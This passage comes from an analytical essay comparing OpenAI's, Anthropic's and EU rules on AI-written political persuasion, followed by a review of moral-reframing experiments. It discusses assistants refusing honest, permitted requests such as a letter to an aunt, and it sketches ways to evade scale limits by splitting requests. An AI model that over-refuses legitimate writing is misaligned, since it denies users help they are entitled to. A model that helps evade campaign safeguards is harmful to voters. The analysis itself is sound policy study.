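Critics can object that OpenAI wrote as if "manipulate" and "target" meant the same thing. The title and first sentence of the 2025 rule are about manipulation, but the company's explanatory note describes a restriction on messages "targeted at specific audiences". In the British example, the assistant declines to write anything "intended to influence a specific demographic group's political views", which would include an honest argument. Nothing in the request for a letter to 32-year-old Black men suggests a trick either. The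 user wants to convince them and could do so with sound reasons.

The rule can therefore be read narrowly or broadly. On the narrow reading, the assistant declines only manipulative messages and could write an honest op-ed for conservatives. On the broad reading, it declines all political persuasion for a specific audience, even if it is honest. The worked examples favour the broad reading. For example, the assistant won't tailor its arguments to the father, even though he isn't asking to be manipulated.

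A defender can reply that OpenAI had to ban all political persuasion aimed at a group to be sure of catching the manipulative kind. Speed limits apply even to a skilled driver on an empty road, because police can measure speed much more easily than danger. Similarly, an assistant can usually tell whether a request names an audience, while even philosophers disagree about where manipulation begins.

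This is a reasonable defence of a broad ban, but not of OpenAI's wording. Legislators don't call a speed limit a ban on reckless driving, and everyone understands that a driver can break it without being reckless. By calling its rule a ban on manipulation, OpenAI implied that a volunteer who wants to write to pensioners is trying to manipulate them. The wording also made it harder to check whether a model was following the rule. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, the company wrote that a public document helps people tell whether a model's behaviour is a bug or a feature. But someone whose request for an honest op-ed was refused could not have told from the 2025 text whether the refusal was intended. OpenAI could fix this by calling the rule a ban on political persuasion aimed at specific people and groups, and admitting that many of the messages it covers are harmless.

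### Respectful letters and appeals to fear

Even with clearer wording, the rule would treat very different messages alike. A niece who wants to appeal to her aunt's faith gets much the same answer as someone who wants to exploit John's insecurities. In John's case, the assistant says it can't write messages that target a specific person or exploit their insecurities, so targeting a specific person is enough for a refusal, as is exploiting their insecurities. Yet reasoning from someone's own beliefs, unlike preying on their insecurities, can be a way of respecting them.

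One reply is that the assistant cannot reliably tell these letters apart, because it hears only from the person who wants to persuade. A sentence such as "your faith asks this of you" may be a fair appeal to a confident believer, but it may also pressure a woman who already fears she is a bad Christian. The niece may know which kind of reader she is writing to without telling the assistant.

Defenders can add that the refusal is only a minor inconvenience for the niece. She can take a general letter about refugees and add the religious part herself, and she may do it better than the assistant would because she has known her aunt for decades. This works well for family letters, but less well for someone writing in a second language or a volunteer addressing a congregation they don't belong to.

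The reply about telling the letters apart is weaker than it seems. An assistant can notice what it is writing without knowing the user's motives. Three of OpenAI's examples openly ask for exploitation, since they mention young Americans' fears, John's insecurities and young Britons' economic anxieties. If those users left the words out, the assistant would have less reason to write a frightening message and might write an ordinary argument instead. But a user who doesn't name the audience can still get most of a tailored message by listing the values it should appeal to. A rule about how a message works would require more judgment than a rule about whom it is for, but might be harder to get around.

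Some harms can't be detected by reading a single message. A campaign can make incompatible promises to tenants and landlords in two separate conversations, and each message may look honest on its own. Checking each message for manipulation would miss this, but an assistant that declines to write for separate groups makes it harder to do. The case for declining is therefore stronger for campaigns that send many versions of a message than for a person writing one letter.

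### The six requests under the 2025 rule

The assistant would clearly decline to write the forty text messages and would offer a single text for all voters instead. The forty messages are strategy and messaging for specific audiences, which OpenAI said it was restricting. A developer who had built a campaign tool on OpenAI's models could not have changed this restriction.

It would also decline the leaflet for older homeowners, which closely resembles the advertisement about young Americans' fears. Either reading of the rule leads to this refusal, because the organiser wants to play on a particular group's fears. The assistant could still write a leaflet for every resident about the other side's housing plan. That leaflet might be alarming too, since the rule did not forbid appeals to fear in messages for a general audience.

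The aunt is a specific individual, so on the broad reading the assistant would offer only a general letter in favour of admitting more refugees. The user could separately ask what the aunt's church teaches about refugees, which is a request for information, and then work the answer into the letter.

Whether the assistant writes the op-ed for conservatives depends on how one reads the rule. Conservatives are not a demographic group in the usual sense, but they are a specific audience. On the narrow reading, the assistant writes the piece, because an honest case for stewardship and self-reliance doesn't manipulate anyone. On the broad reading, it offers an op-ed for general readers instead. The campaigner can then ask for one that emphasises stewardship and self-reliance, and will probably get nearly the same article. The rule therefore barely restricts the campaigner, but it also does little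 for conservative readers.

The rule doesn't address the problem with the dairy farmer's post, which is that the farmer doesn't exist. If the user says the post is for farmers, the assistant declines because of the audience. If the user doesn't mention an audience, or wants to reach the general public, the rule may not apply at all. A defender of the restrictive view therefore needs a separate rule against impersonation.

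The 67-year-old Baptist Republican would get much the same answer as the father. The assistant would explain that it can't tailor political persuasion, provide information about immigration that might interest someone of that age, and give general arguments for the other side, but it would not build a case on Baptist beliefs. OpenAI's worry about impostors is valid here, because a campaigner could pose as this user and copy the best arguments into a message for Baptists. But that campaigner could also ask for a Christian case for immigration without naming an audience. The honest user has no reason to disguise the request and so is more likely to go without the argument, even though this is the only one of the six requests that comes from the person to be persuaded.

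## The case for limiting scale, deception and personal data

People who hold a third view think the audience named in a request matters less than how the message is made and sent. A ban on targeting groups treats a niece writing to her aunt much like a campaign texting half a million voters. Under the third view, an assistant may write for conservatives, churchgoers or a particular aunt, but it should refuse to mass-produce campaign messages, disguise who is behind them, or target them using data that people never agreed to share for that purpose.

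These limits address different worries. The limit on scale is meant to address messages that critics never see, and the limit on deception is meant to address people who win trust with a false identity. The limit on personal data protects people such as a woman who gave a pharmacy her age and a petition site her religion, and did not expect a party to combine the two to pick her messages. Someone could have one of these worries without the others. Among the organisations that have written such rules, OpenAI puts most weight on scale, Anthropic on deception and the European Union on personal data.

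### OpenAI's limit on scale

OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, a help page on the company's usage policies, defines political campaigning as generating or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" that advocates, directly or by implication, for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. The rules apply to everyone, including volunteers with no official role, and OpenAI may restrict the accounts of people who break them.

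Campaigns can still use OpenAI's models to summarise polls, write internal memos, analyse data and suggest slogans. The models can also help draft remarks for a person to deliver, such as a speech, a script or talking points. The help page doesn't prohibit tailoring these remarks, so it would allow a candidate to ask for one speech for a union hall and another for a church supper.

The same candidate could not use the models to turn those speeches into emails for union members and churchgoers. OpenAI prohibits individualised or segmented campaign messages for distribution, even if a human reviews them first. It also prohibits using the models to assess which voter or donor should receive which message, connecting campaign messages to outside tools that send them, and building chatbots that talk to voters.

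Human review makes no difference here, although it is the main safeguard in many other uses of AI. One possible reason is that it hardly slows a campaign down. A reviewer could catch a false claim or an insulting phrase, but one member of staff can approve forty texts in a morning, and the campaign can send them to everyone on its list that afternoon. By contrast, a candidate has to give forty speeches in person, and reporters can compare them. OpenAI does not give this reason. It says it wants to allow the public, civil society and governments more time to adapt to AI, which suggests that it may loosen the limits later.

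OpenAI advises campaigns to ask whether they are building a workflow that creates or adapts messages at scale, or that automates sending them. This test is sensible for people who know their own plans, but it has some strange results. A phone script for volunteers counts as remarks that a person will deliver, though two hundred volunteers reading it aloud can reach thousands of voters in an evening. A campaign email is on the list of prohibited uses even if every supporter gets the same one. OpenAI therefore seems less concerned with how many versions of a message exist than with how many people a machine-written text can reach without anyone speaking to them.

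OpenAI's definition of campaigning also leaves out much of politics. It usually doesn't cover persuasive messages about climate bills, refugee admissions or carbon taxes, because these are not candidates or parties, and they become ballot measures only if voters decide on them directly. OpenAI separately prohibits lobbying, which might cover some of these messages, but the help page doesn't define lobbying.

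### Anthropic's move towards rules on deception

Anthropic began with a broader ban and has narrowed it twice. *U.S. elections readiness* (2024) described a general ban on using the company's products for political campaigning and lobbying. Users objected that the ban also hindered policy research, civic education and political writing. In August 2025, *Usage policy update* (2025) announced that from 15 September the company would instead prohibit uses that were deceptive, disrupted democratic processes or involved voter and campaign targeting.

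The targeting rule covered "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data", as quoted in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026). Unlike a limit on audiences, this rule did not cover an op-ed for conservatives, because writing one doesn't require any reader's profile. The letter to the aunt is less clear, because "she is 71, devout and worried about crime" is a small profile of an individual. But Anthropic probably had voter databases in mind. It said it wanted to stop misleading or invasive activity, and a niece who draws on what she knows about her aunt is neither misleading anyone nor invading anyone's privacy.

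The targeting rule lasted just over a year. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced a new policy on 8 October 2026, in force since 12 November, and Rijo reports that it no longer bans personalised targeting. Anthropic described most of its changes as clarifications, but this one goes further, because a campaign that uses individual data to personalise honest messages would have broken the old policy and may well comply with the new one.

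Anthropic's *Usage Policy* now concentrates on deception. One section, which covers commercial as well as political activity, forbids fake people, accounts and news outlets that mislead readers about who is speaking or how many people hold a view. It also forbids concealing who sponsors a message meant to influence public opinion, and spreading material through supposedly independent websites to hide its common source. Anthropic combined these rules, previously scattered across several sections, after finding that state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run networks of fake accounts and news sites.

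Under a separate section on elections, users may not generate automated messages to voters at scale that conceal their artificial origin, spread false or misleading information about candidates or policies, or use deception or intimidation to keep people from voting. A campaign therefore seems free to send machine-written texts in very large numbers if they are true and it doesn't hide their origin.

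Anthropic still limits the use of personal data, but through general privacy rules. Users may not break privacy laws or gather private information without permission. They also may not combine data from several sources into profiles to sell or share without the consent of the people profiled, but this rule applies only if the profiles serve another use that Anthropic forbids. Anthropic no longer seems to forbid honest personalised campaigning.

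Anthropic's new policy is an improvement if the main worry is lies and fake authors, because it describes them in more detail and does not restrict honest campaigners. But at least where privacy law is weak, dropping the targeting rule removed the part that mattered to people who think voters should not have to wonder what a party knows about them.

### The European Union's limit on personal data

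The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900 on the transparency and targeting of political advertising* (2024) adds to Europe's already fairly strong privacy law. The regulation entered into force on 9 April 2024, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke (2024), but most of it began to apply only on 10 October 2025. The exceptions were Article 3, which contains the definitions, and Article 5(1), which concerns discrimination against sponsors based on where they live or are established.

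The legal scholar van Drunen notes that Article 3 gave EU law its first definition of political advertising. The term covers messages by or for a political actor, such as a party or candidate, unless they are purely private or commercial. It also covers messages from anyone else that are liable and designed to influence an election, a referendum, people's votes or the making of a law. Paid advertising for a climate bill is therefore political advertising in the EU, although it would usually fall outside OpenAI's definition of campaigning.

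The European Union defines targeting as processing personal data to show an advertisement only to certain people, or to keep it from them, usually with tailored content. An advertisement about stewardship of the land in a conservative newspaper is tailored but not targeted under this definition, because the advertiser knows nothing about any individual reader.

Article 18 allows advertisers to target online political advertising with personal data only if the organisation using the data collected them from the person concerned, and that person gave explicit consent to their use specifically for political advertising. Both conditions were in the negotiators' provisional deal, which PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Transparency and targeting of political advertising* summarised. Nobody may use these techniques to profile people with especially sensitive data, such as their ethnicity, religion, political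 opinions or health. A party therefore can't buy a list of churchgoers from a data broker and target them online, or profile people by their faith even if they consent. The article also protects people who are at least a year below voting age.

Under Article 19, those who target advertisements must keep records and help recipients understand why they were targeted. Political advertisements must also carry clear labels showing who paid for them and how much, as the European Commission explains. The labels make tailored messages easier to answer, since a journalist can at least find out who is sending them.

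The regulation doesn't cover opinions that people express in a personal capacity, or opinions in a newspaper under its editor's control unless someone else pays for them. Its labelling rules apply only to advertising services, so they don't cover an unpaid post that a user uploads to a social network. The targeting rules also apply to a party that prepares and sends advertisements with its own staff. The regulation does not restrict the content of advertisements, so a frightening one is lawful under these rules if it carries the right label and the advertiser has handled the data properly.

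European Union rules are less clear about AI companies. They count preparing a political advertisement as an advertising service, but exclude ancillary work that has no direct influence on the content, such as printing and computer services. A company whose assistant drafts a party's advertisement provides a computer service, but it has far more influence on the wording than a printer does.

Two of the largest sellers of online advertising responded by leaving the market. Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop running political advertisements in the EU before the rules applied, and Meta announced the same in July 2025. Both complained that the rules were legally uncertain and hard to carry out. The regulation allows political advertising, including untargeted advertising, but campaigns could no longer buy any from these companies. This probably hurt small and new parties most,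 since a party with few followers needs advertisements to reach strangers. Similarly, if a limit on AI persuasion is expensive to apply, an AI company may find it cheaper to refuse every request that comes near it.

### What an assistant can see in one conversation

Applying these limits requires knowing how many people will receive a message, who is really sending it and where the data used to tailor it came from, but an assistant in a single conversation knows little of this.

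An AI assistant can tell how many versions of a message a user requests, but not how many people will receive each one. A request for forty versions of a text message is unlikely to be for a private letter. A request for one version might read the same whether the message is for a book club or for 500,000 phones. OpenAI's limit is therefore easiest to apply to a user who pastes in everything at once, who may simply be the most candid.

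The source of the data is harder for an assistant to see. A segment such as "retired women in rural counties" contains no personal data. The campaign uses personal data later, when it matches names and telephone numbers to its segments, often in other software. The assistant takes part only if someone uploads a voter file and asks it to sort the voters. It can then easily follow OpenAI's rule, which prohibits deciding who should receive which campaign message, whatever the source of the data. It couldn't apply the EU's rule as confidently, because a spreadsheet with a column headed "consent" may not show what people agreed to.

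An assistant also has to take the user's word for who they are. It can refuse the carbon tax opponent who admits that the dairy farmer doesn't exist. But if the same person begins with "I milk eighty cows and this tax will finish me", the assistant will probably believe them. It should, because most people who say this are farmers. Hidden sponsorship is even harder to detect, because whoever publishes the message decides afterwards whether to name the sponsor.

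Limits on scale and personal data work much better for AI agents, which can operate other software, than for ordinary chats, where the limits depend mostly on what users choose to reveal. A campaign might give an agent access to its voter file and texting service and tell it to write and send the messages. The agent could then count the recipients, inspect the data and see whose name appears at the bottom of each message.

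### Many small requests

A campaign that can't get forty texts in one conversation can request them one at a time in separate conversations. Each request is for one honest text to one group, so none looks like part of a mass mailing. Twenty volunteers could finish the job with two requests each, and someone with basic programming skills could automate it. A limit that allows small requests but not large ones may therefore stop only people who haven't thought of dividing up the work.

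Limits on deception are much easier to enforce than limits on scale when a company judges one request at a time. A post attributed to an invented farmer is deceptive even if it is the only one, so the company can refuse it without finding any others. A text message to pensioners becomes part of a mass campaign only because of the other texts, or because of how many people receive it. OpenAI lists campaign texts among its prohibited uses, so a single one may already break its rules, but the assistant would have to know that a campaign meant to distribute it.

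A company can also look for patterns across conversations. Anthropic uses automated classifiers to detect possible violations and has a team that investigates coordinated abuse. It forbids users from creating multiple accounts to avoid detection, get around a product's safeguards, or generate similar inputs that "otherwise violate" the policy. These measures help against a network of fake farmers but do much less about forty honest texts that a campaign openly signs, because Anthropic no longer prohibits those, even when a user asks for all forty at once.

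Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from one week. About 0.51% were specifically about elections or voting, and about 0.002%, or roughly five conversations, contained requests that broke the company's election rules. Anthropic published these figures in October, when its ban on personalised targeting was still in force. They suggest that few people ask outright for help with forbidden campaigning, but they don't measure how many campaigns divide their work into requests that would each look like ordinary help with writing.

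A company that searches harder for forty related messages among millions of conversations has to compare what different people write about politics, which many of them would consider private. It will also make mistakes. Thirty members of a congregation who write to their neighbours about refugees in the same week may look like a coordinated operation, and in a sense they are one. Rijo points out that Anthropic may act under its new policy when it suspects a violation, whereas the old policy referred to cases where it had learned of one. Anthropic has also added warnings and limits on use to its possible responses, so a mistaken suspicion doesn't have to lead to anyone losing their account.

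People who make this objection sometimes confuse an organiser who splits up a job with many people who happen to want the same thing. Suppose ten thousand people each ask an assistant for help with a letter to a relative about refugees. Together they might reach as many readers as a texting campaign. But each writer knows the reader, signs the letter and may have to defend it in person. They have no hidden sponsor and no central plan to tell different families different things, so a limit on scale shouldn't apply to them. The company whose model drafts all ten thousand letters does operate at scale, so it has to make sure that its model doesn't covertly favour one side.

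The objection remains strong when the organiser is determined. A campaign can split its requests among several companies, or run an openly available model on its own computers, so that no AI company sees the whole operation. The messages come together again only at delivery, where an advertising platform or bulk texting service can count them and usually knows who is paying. This is a good reason to apply limits on scale and data to the people who sponsor, target and publish advertisements, as the European Union does with most of its duties. The EU's labelling rules also have a gap, since they don't apply to messages and calls that involve no advertising service. A party can avoid them by having volunteers send texts from their own phones.

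### The six requests under each set of rules

The table applies OpenAI's help page, Anthropic's policy since November 2026 and the EU regulation to the six sample requests. The EU column covers what someone may do with the finished message, because the regulation governs advertising, not what an assistant may draft.

| Request | OpenAI: may the assistant write it? | Anthropic: may the assistant write it? | European Union: may someone send or publish it? |
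|---|---|---|---|
| Op-ed on a climate bill for conservatives | Probably. A bill is not a candidate, party or ballot measure, though the ban on lobbying might apply. | Yes, if it is accurate and does not hide a sponsor. | Yes. The regulation does not cover it unless someone pays for its publication. |
| Letter to a devout aunt about refugees | Yes. This is not campaigning. | Yes, if it is accurate. | Yes. It is a personal opinion. |
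| Forty versions of a campaign text message | No, even if staff review every version. | Yes, if the texts are accurate, name their real sender and do not conceal their artificial origin. | If the texts count as online advertising, the campaign may target them with personal data only with explicit consent, and may not profile people by religion, ethnicity or politics. |
| Leaflet that plays on older homeowners' fears | Probably not, because it is a segmented message against a party. | Yes, if its claims are accurate and it does not try to frighten people out of voting. | Yes. If the party pays an advertising service to distribute it, it needs a label. |
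| Post by an invented dairy farmer | No. It is a fake testimonial. | No. The author is a fake persona. | An unpaid post needs no label. A paid one has to name its sponsor. |
| A Baptist Republican, 67, who asks the assistant to change their mind | Yes. This is not campaigning. | Yes, if the assistant does not deceive them. | The regulation does not apply, because nobody is advertising. |

All these rules allow the letter to the aunt and the request from the 67-year-old, but an assistant that followed OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec would have declined to tailor its arguments in either case. The usage policies also come from OpenAI. A user who read only the help page would have had no reason to expect a refusal.

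The rules differ most on the forty text messages. OpenAI prohibits them because of their number and the way the campaign will send them, while Anthropic permits them if they are honest. In the EU, the answer depends on how the campaign chooses the recipients. If it sends all forty versions to everyone, or publishes them on its website, it isn't targeting anybody under the regulation. Either approach would also let critics compare the versions. An assistant could encourage publication by offering to write both the texts and a public page showing all forty, though it couldn't make the campaign publish the page.

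Both companies would refuse the dairy farmer's post as it stands, but OpenAI's grounds are slightly weaker. Its ban on fake testimonials appears on a page about campaigning for or against candidates, parties and ballot measures, and an ordinary carbon tax is none of these. OpenAI could instead rely on its separate policy on impersonation.

This approach leaves out cases like the leaflet for older homeowners. OpenAI would probably refuse to help with it because of how the party will distribute it, but the same organiser could get help with an equally frightening speech to a room full of pensioners. Anthropic forbids abusive practices that exploit people because of their age, but that rule is in a section on fraud. Its examples are pyramid schemes, predatory lending and abusive debt collection, so it may not cover a leaflet about building heights. If every claim in the leaflet is true and the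 party's name is on it, its author has deceived nobody and used nobody's data. Any remaining objection is to how the leaflet influences its readers.

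## Does arguing from the audience's values persuade?

Defenders and critics of tailoring both tend to assume that it works. Researchers have tested this assumption for moral reframing since the early 2010s, using messages written by people. The early experiments found large effects, but several careful attempts to repeat them have found none.

### The first experiments

Feinberg and Willer (2013), in *The moral roots of environmental attitudes*, first studied how environmentalists argue. Their assistants rated 51 online videos and 232 newspaper op-eds and found that both relied more on harm and care than on any other moral value. Because liberals rank care higher than conservatives do, the researchers suspected that campaigners were mostly speaking to people who already agreed with them.

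To test this, they recruited 308 Americans through Craigslist, a classified ads website, and randomly gave each of them one of three texts. One described the destruction of nature and urged readers to care for it. Another described how contaminated the environment had become and urged readers to clean and purify it. The control group read a history of neckties.

Among the more conservative participants, those who read the purity text scored 0.60 points higher on environmental attitudes than those who read the care text, and 0.39 points higher than those who read about neckties. They were also more inclined to believe in global warming. Liberals scored about the same whichever text they read, so the usual gap in environmental attitudes between liberals and conservatives almost disappeared among people who read the purity text.

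However, the two environmental texts differed in their photographs as well as their moral values. Those with the purity text showed smog over a city, a person drinking contaminated water and a forest full of rubbish. Those with the care text showed tree stumps, a barren coral reef and land cracked by drought. Conservatives may simply worry more about dirty drinking water than about reefs.

The participants also leaned left. The "conservative" results are estimates for someone one standard deviation (a measure of spread) to the right of the average participant. That person would score about 4.4 on a scale from 1 (extremely liberal) to 7 (extremely conservative), which is barely right of centre.

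In 2015 the same two researchers published four more experiments, in which they reframed conservative positions for liberals as well as liberal positions for conservatives. Participants answered on five-point scales, and the table shows the results converted to a scale from 0 to 100.

| Position | Reframed argument | Comparison text | Participants | Who moved, and by how much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
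| Universal health care | Purity: uninsured people mean more infected and diseased Americans | Fairness | 258 | Conservatives, by 6.5 points on universal health care (possibly chance) and 9.5 on Obamacare, the 2010 health law |
| High military spending | Fairness: the forces help disadvantaged people get ahead | Loyalty and authority | 306 | Liberals, by 13 points |
| Same-sex marriage | Loyalty: same-sex couples are patriotic Americans | Fairness, or an article about skiing | 261 | Conservatives, by 14.5 points compared with fairness and 13 compared with skiing |
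| English as the official language | Fairness: immigrants would face less discrimination | An article about neckties | 278 | Liberals, by 10.5 points |

The marriage experiment is the most useful of the four because it compared the reframed argument, which appealed to loyalty, with both a conventional argument about fairness and a neutral text about skiing. Conservatives who read the fairness argument were no more supportive of same-sex marriage than those who read about skiing, so it seems not to have persuaded them. But the estimated effect of the loyalty argument is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) from half a point to more than 25 points.

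The health care experiment also shows that a reframed argument can be ugly. A campaigner might well refuse to describe uninsured people as a source of infection, even if doing so won conservatives over.

### Attacking and supporting candidates

Voelkel and Feinberg (2018), in *Morally Reframed Arguments Can Affect Support for Political Candidates*, tested this technique during the 2016 American presidential election. Ten weeks before the vote, 397 people read a short online message attacking Donald Trump. One version accused him of disloyalty, partly for avoiding the draft during the Vietnam War. The other accused him of unfairness, especially towards Muslims. Conservatives who read the loyalty version rated their likelihood of voting for him at 56 out of 100 on average, compared with 75 among those who read the fairness version. The version made no clear difference among moderates or liberals.

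A gap of 19 points would be very large in a real campaign, but it comes from only 85 conservatives, and its confidence interval runs from 6 to 32 points. In a group this small, only a large difference can be statistically significant, so significant results tend to exaggerate the true effect. The experiment also had no control group, so the gap could mean that the loyalty message put conservatives off Trump or that the fairness message annoyed them into defending him.

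A parallel experiment on Hillary Clinton, with 392 participants, gave weaker results. Liberals who read that she had taken millions of dollars from Wall Street banks for speeches rated their likelihood of voting for her at 63, compared with 76 for those who read that she had failed American soldiers and an ambassador in Benghazi. But both groups were equally willing to accept her as president, and the statistics did not establish that liberals reacted differently from other people. As with Trump, the two versions made different accusations, so the accusations themselves may have moved readers regardless of the moral language.

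Voelkel, Mernyk and Willer (2023), in *Moral reframing increases support for economically progressive candidates*, avoided several of these problems by keeping the policies the same and changing only the values used to defend them. Participants read about Scott Miller, a fictional Democrat running for president in 2020, who wanted to create jobs, raise the minimum wage and give parents paid leave. In one version of his speech, he defended these policies by appealing to economic justice, fairness and compassion. In another, he appealed to values connected with loyalty, authority and sanctity, which the researchers call binding values. For example, he said that respect for hard-working Americans was a sacred national tradition.

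The first experiment had 2,443 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The second had a nationally representative sample of about 1,700 people. The researchers preregistered the second experiment, which means they published their hypotheses and methods in advance. This makes it harder to pick whichever analysis looks best afterwards.

Conservatives' support for Miller was 13 points higher after the binding speech than after the justice speech in the first experiment, and 10 points higher in the second. These are estimates for people who call themselves moderately conservative, a tougher audience than the near-centrists of the earlier studies. Moderates' support was also higher after the binding speech, by 5 points and then 4, which surprised the researchers. Liberals' support was slightly lower, but the difference could have been due to chance.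 In the first experiment, a control group learned Miller's policies without hearing about his values. Conservatives liked him no better after the justice speech than in this control group, so the binding speech seems to have produced the 13-point gain.

Miller's values mattered more to conservatives than how ambitious his policies were. A bolder platform, with a higher minimum wage and more generous leave, raised support across the whole sample by only 4 points in the first experiment and a statistically insignificant 1 point in the second.

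The results on voting were less clear. When the researchers asked people to choose between Miller and Trump, conservatives in the first experiment were more likely to pick Miller if he had given the binding speech. In the second, the binding speech helped him overall, but the data did not show a larger effect among conservatives than among others.

Miller also had an advantage over real candidates, because participants knew only what the researchers told them about him and no opponent answered him. A real progressive who campaigned on patriotism would face advertisements telling conservatives not to believe him. Voelkel and colleagues accept that such replies could weaken the effect. They suggest that appeals to deeply held values might withstand replies better than other appeals, but they did not test this.

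Reframing can also reduce enthusiasm among a candidate's supporters. Extremely liberal participants and strong Democrats tended to prefer Miller's justice speech, so reframing could hurt him in a primary. *Liberals hesitate to share progressive causes framed with conservative moral language* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a study that found a similar reluctance on social media. A reframed post may therefore persuade conservatives who see it but reach fewer of them if it depends on liberals to share it.

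### Why reframing might work

One explanation is that a reframed argument gives readers a reason they can accept. The 2015 experiments offer some support for this. Liberals who read the fairness case for military spending became more likely to believe that the military reduces inequality, and this belief statistically accounted for part of their increased support. In the experiment on official English, the researchers also measured how much participants valued fairness. Those who valued it highly compared with other moral concerns moved by about 12 points, while those who valued it less did not move detectably. This comparison is better evidence than a difference between liberals and conservatives, who differ in many ways besides their values.

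Feinberg and Willer raised a rival explanation in 2013, that conservatives assumed whoever wrote the purity text was a fellow conservative. Voelkel and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for candidates. People may have seen Miller as a less loyal Democrat, which would explain why he also gained support among moderates.

The candidate experiments cannot show whether Miller won support by giving people good reasons or by sounding like their sort of person. Participants who thought he shared their values supported him more, but either could have given them that impression. The finding is also only a correlation, because the researchers randomly assigned the speeches but could not assign people's impressions of him.

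An experiment could separate the explanations by varying the argument and the author independently. Four groups of conservatives would read either a patriotic case for a climate bill or the ordinary argument about harm and care, written by someone who says she is either a liberal or a fellow conservative. If readers are persuaded by an argument that fits their values, the patriotic text should work even when a liberal signs it. If they are persuaded by the author's identity, the conservative writer should do well with either argument, and the liberal writer should do badly with both.

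*Disagreement Spillovers* (2024) uses a related design to study the effect of the source. All participants read the same recommendation on trade policy, but for some, the source also takes a moral stance on a social issue. The researchers ask participants for their views on that issue beforehand, so they know who agrees with the stance. Since the stance is not an argument about trade, any effect on opinions about trade most likely comes from how people see the source.

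Evidence is mixed on whether conservatives respond better to other conservatives. In *Do Environmental Messages Emphasising Binding Morals Promote Conservatives' Pro-Environmentalism?*, Kim, Hammond and Milfont (2023) cite research that supports using conservative messengers for environmental appeals and two studies that did not support it.

If reframing works mostly by making the writer seem to belong to the audience's group, writers who are honest about being outsiders will be less persuasive than the experiments suggest, because readers of texts like the purity article could imagine that the author was conservative.

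Some critics doubt that the experiments show much about moral differences. *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives* argues that conservatives endorse all the moral foundations about equally, so arguments from care and fairness should work on them too, and that the 2015 experiments were not designed to test whether they do. *The Argument and Some Objections* asks why reframing would seem to work if the evidence for moral differences between groups is weak. One answer is that a reframed text may also be more vivid, or raise a problem that conservatives already care about, as the photograph of contaminated water may have done.

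*Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values* (2026) examined real discussions on many topics and found that persuasion tends to go together with similarity in the values people express. But people weren't assigned arguments at random, so the link may arise because those who already nearly agree express similar values and also persuade each other more easily.

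### Failed replications

Kim and colleagues tried to reproduce the environmental findings in a preregistered experiment in February 2021. They wrote three short messages about protecting nature, based on loyalty, authority and purity. In a pilot study with 96 people, roughly two-thirds correctly identified the value behind each message. They then gave 705 other American adults either one of these messages or a plain one that made the same request without the moral appeal. Because the plain message also argued for protecting nature, this design measures the gain from tailoring more directly than a comparison with a message about neckties.

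On a seven-point scale, participants rated how likely they were to do things such as composting and reusing bags. Among those who read the plain message, intentions fell by 0.15 points with each step towards the conservative end of the political scale. A message that appealed especially to conservatives should have made this decline less steep. The decline was 0.12 points per step with the loyalty message, 0.18 with purity and 0.21 with authority, and none of these differed significantly from 0.15. The messages also did not make conservatives more interested in receiving information about protecting the environment.

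This replication differed from the 2013 experiment, which asked about attitudes and laws instead of household habits. Fewer than a third of the participants were conservative, and the researchers acknowledge that their messages may have been too weak. But other replications have failed too. Voit, Twardawski and Fischer (2026), in *The limits of moral framing in promoting pro-environmentalism*, repeated work from a well-known 2016 paper, *Red, white, and blue enough to be green*, which had reported that patriotic appeals narrowed the divide between liberals and conservatives. In two preregistered studies, appeals to conservative values did not narrow the divide in either attitudes or intended behaviour. Kim and colleagues describe an earlier unpublished replication of the 2016 paper that also failed, but they also cite a 2021 study that reproduced the purity result in Turkey.

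Results on other subjects are just as uneven:

- On refugees, *Moral Foundational Framing and Its Impact on Attitudes and Behaviours* found that appeals to care and fairness increased support for a pro-refugee candidate. They did not change people's views on refugee numbers or refugee policy, and no moral appeal changed behaviour.
- On the use of AI in health care, *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* describes an experiment in which emphasising different moral values changed liberals' support but not conservatives'.
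- On abortion, Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla cite a field experiment in which canvassers fitted each conversation to the values the other person had expressed, and support for abortion rights rose.

Moral arguments may not be necessary to persuade people. *Moral Frames Are Persuasive and Moralize Attitudes* reports three experiments, with 4,756 Americans in total, on messages opposing surveillance technology and hiring algorithms. Moral and non-moral arguments both persuaded people, but the moral ones also made people see the issue more as a matter of right and wrong, which could make them less willing to compromise.

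According to Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla, Feinberg and Willer, who support reframing, think it failed in some studies because the researchers wrote poor messages. In their view, a reframed message has to arouse the right moral emotion and sound right to its audience. This is plausible, and the purity text of 2013 did make conservatives feel more disgust than the care text did. But if researchers judge a message good only after it has worked, no experiment can count against reframing. The explanation also doesn't much help a campaigner, who has to choose a message before knowing whether it works. If specialists who test their wording in advance often fail to persuade conservatives, a volunteer with a single draft should not expect to do better.

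### Comparisons, delay and the wider evidence

Studies disagree partly because they compare different things. Joyal-Desmarais tested messages promoting a non-profit organisation on 1,101 people. The messages fitted their political orientation, clashed with it or were neutral. Both the fitting and the clashing messages affected persuasion. An experiment that compares only fitting and clashing messages therefore counts the harm done by the clash as part of the benefit of the fit. The research using attacks on Trump and Clinton has this problem, so it cannot measure the gain from tailoring.

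Few of these studies followed people for long. In *Moral reframing of messages about mask-wearing during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla report that videos appealing to loyalty and liberty reduced conservatives' anti-mask beliefs for at least a week. In a 2013 experiment on recycling by Kidwell and colleagues, effects persisted over 14 weeks. The candidate experiments, however, measured support only immediately after people had read the message.

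Studies of persuasion in general suggest that large effects are unusual. Across 76 American experiments on climate attitudes, with 76,033 participants, messages and other interventions raised attitude scores by an average of 0.08 standard deviations compared with a control group. That is about two points on a 0–100 scale if answers have a standard deviation of 25 to 30 points. The effect did not differ significantly by type of intervention or by participants' politics. *The Behavioral Impact of Moral Appeals* (2026), a meta-analysis of moral appeals of all kinds, describes the evidence on behaviour as mixed.

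### What size of effect to expect

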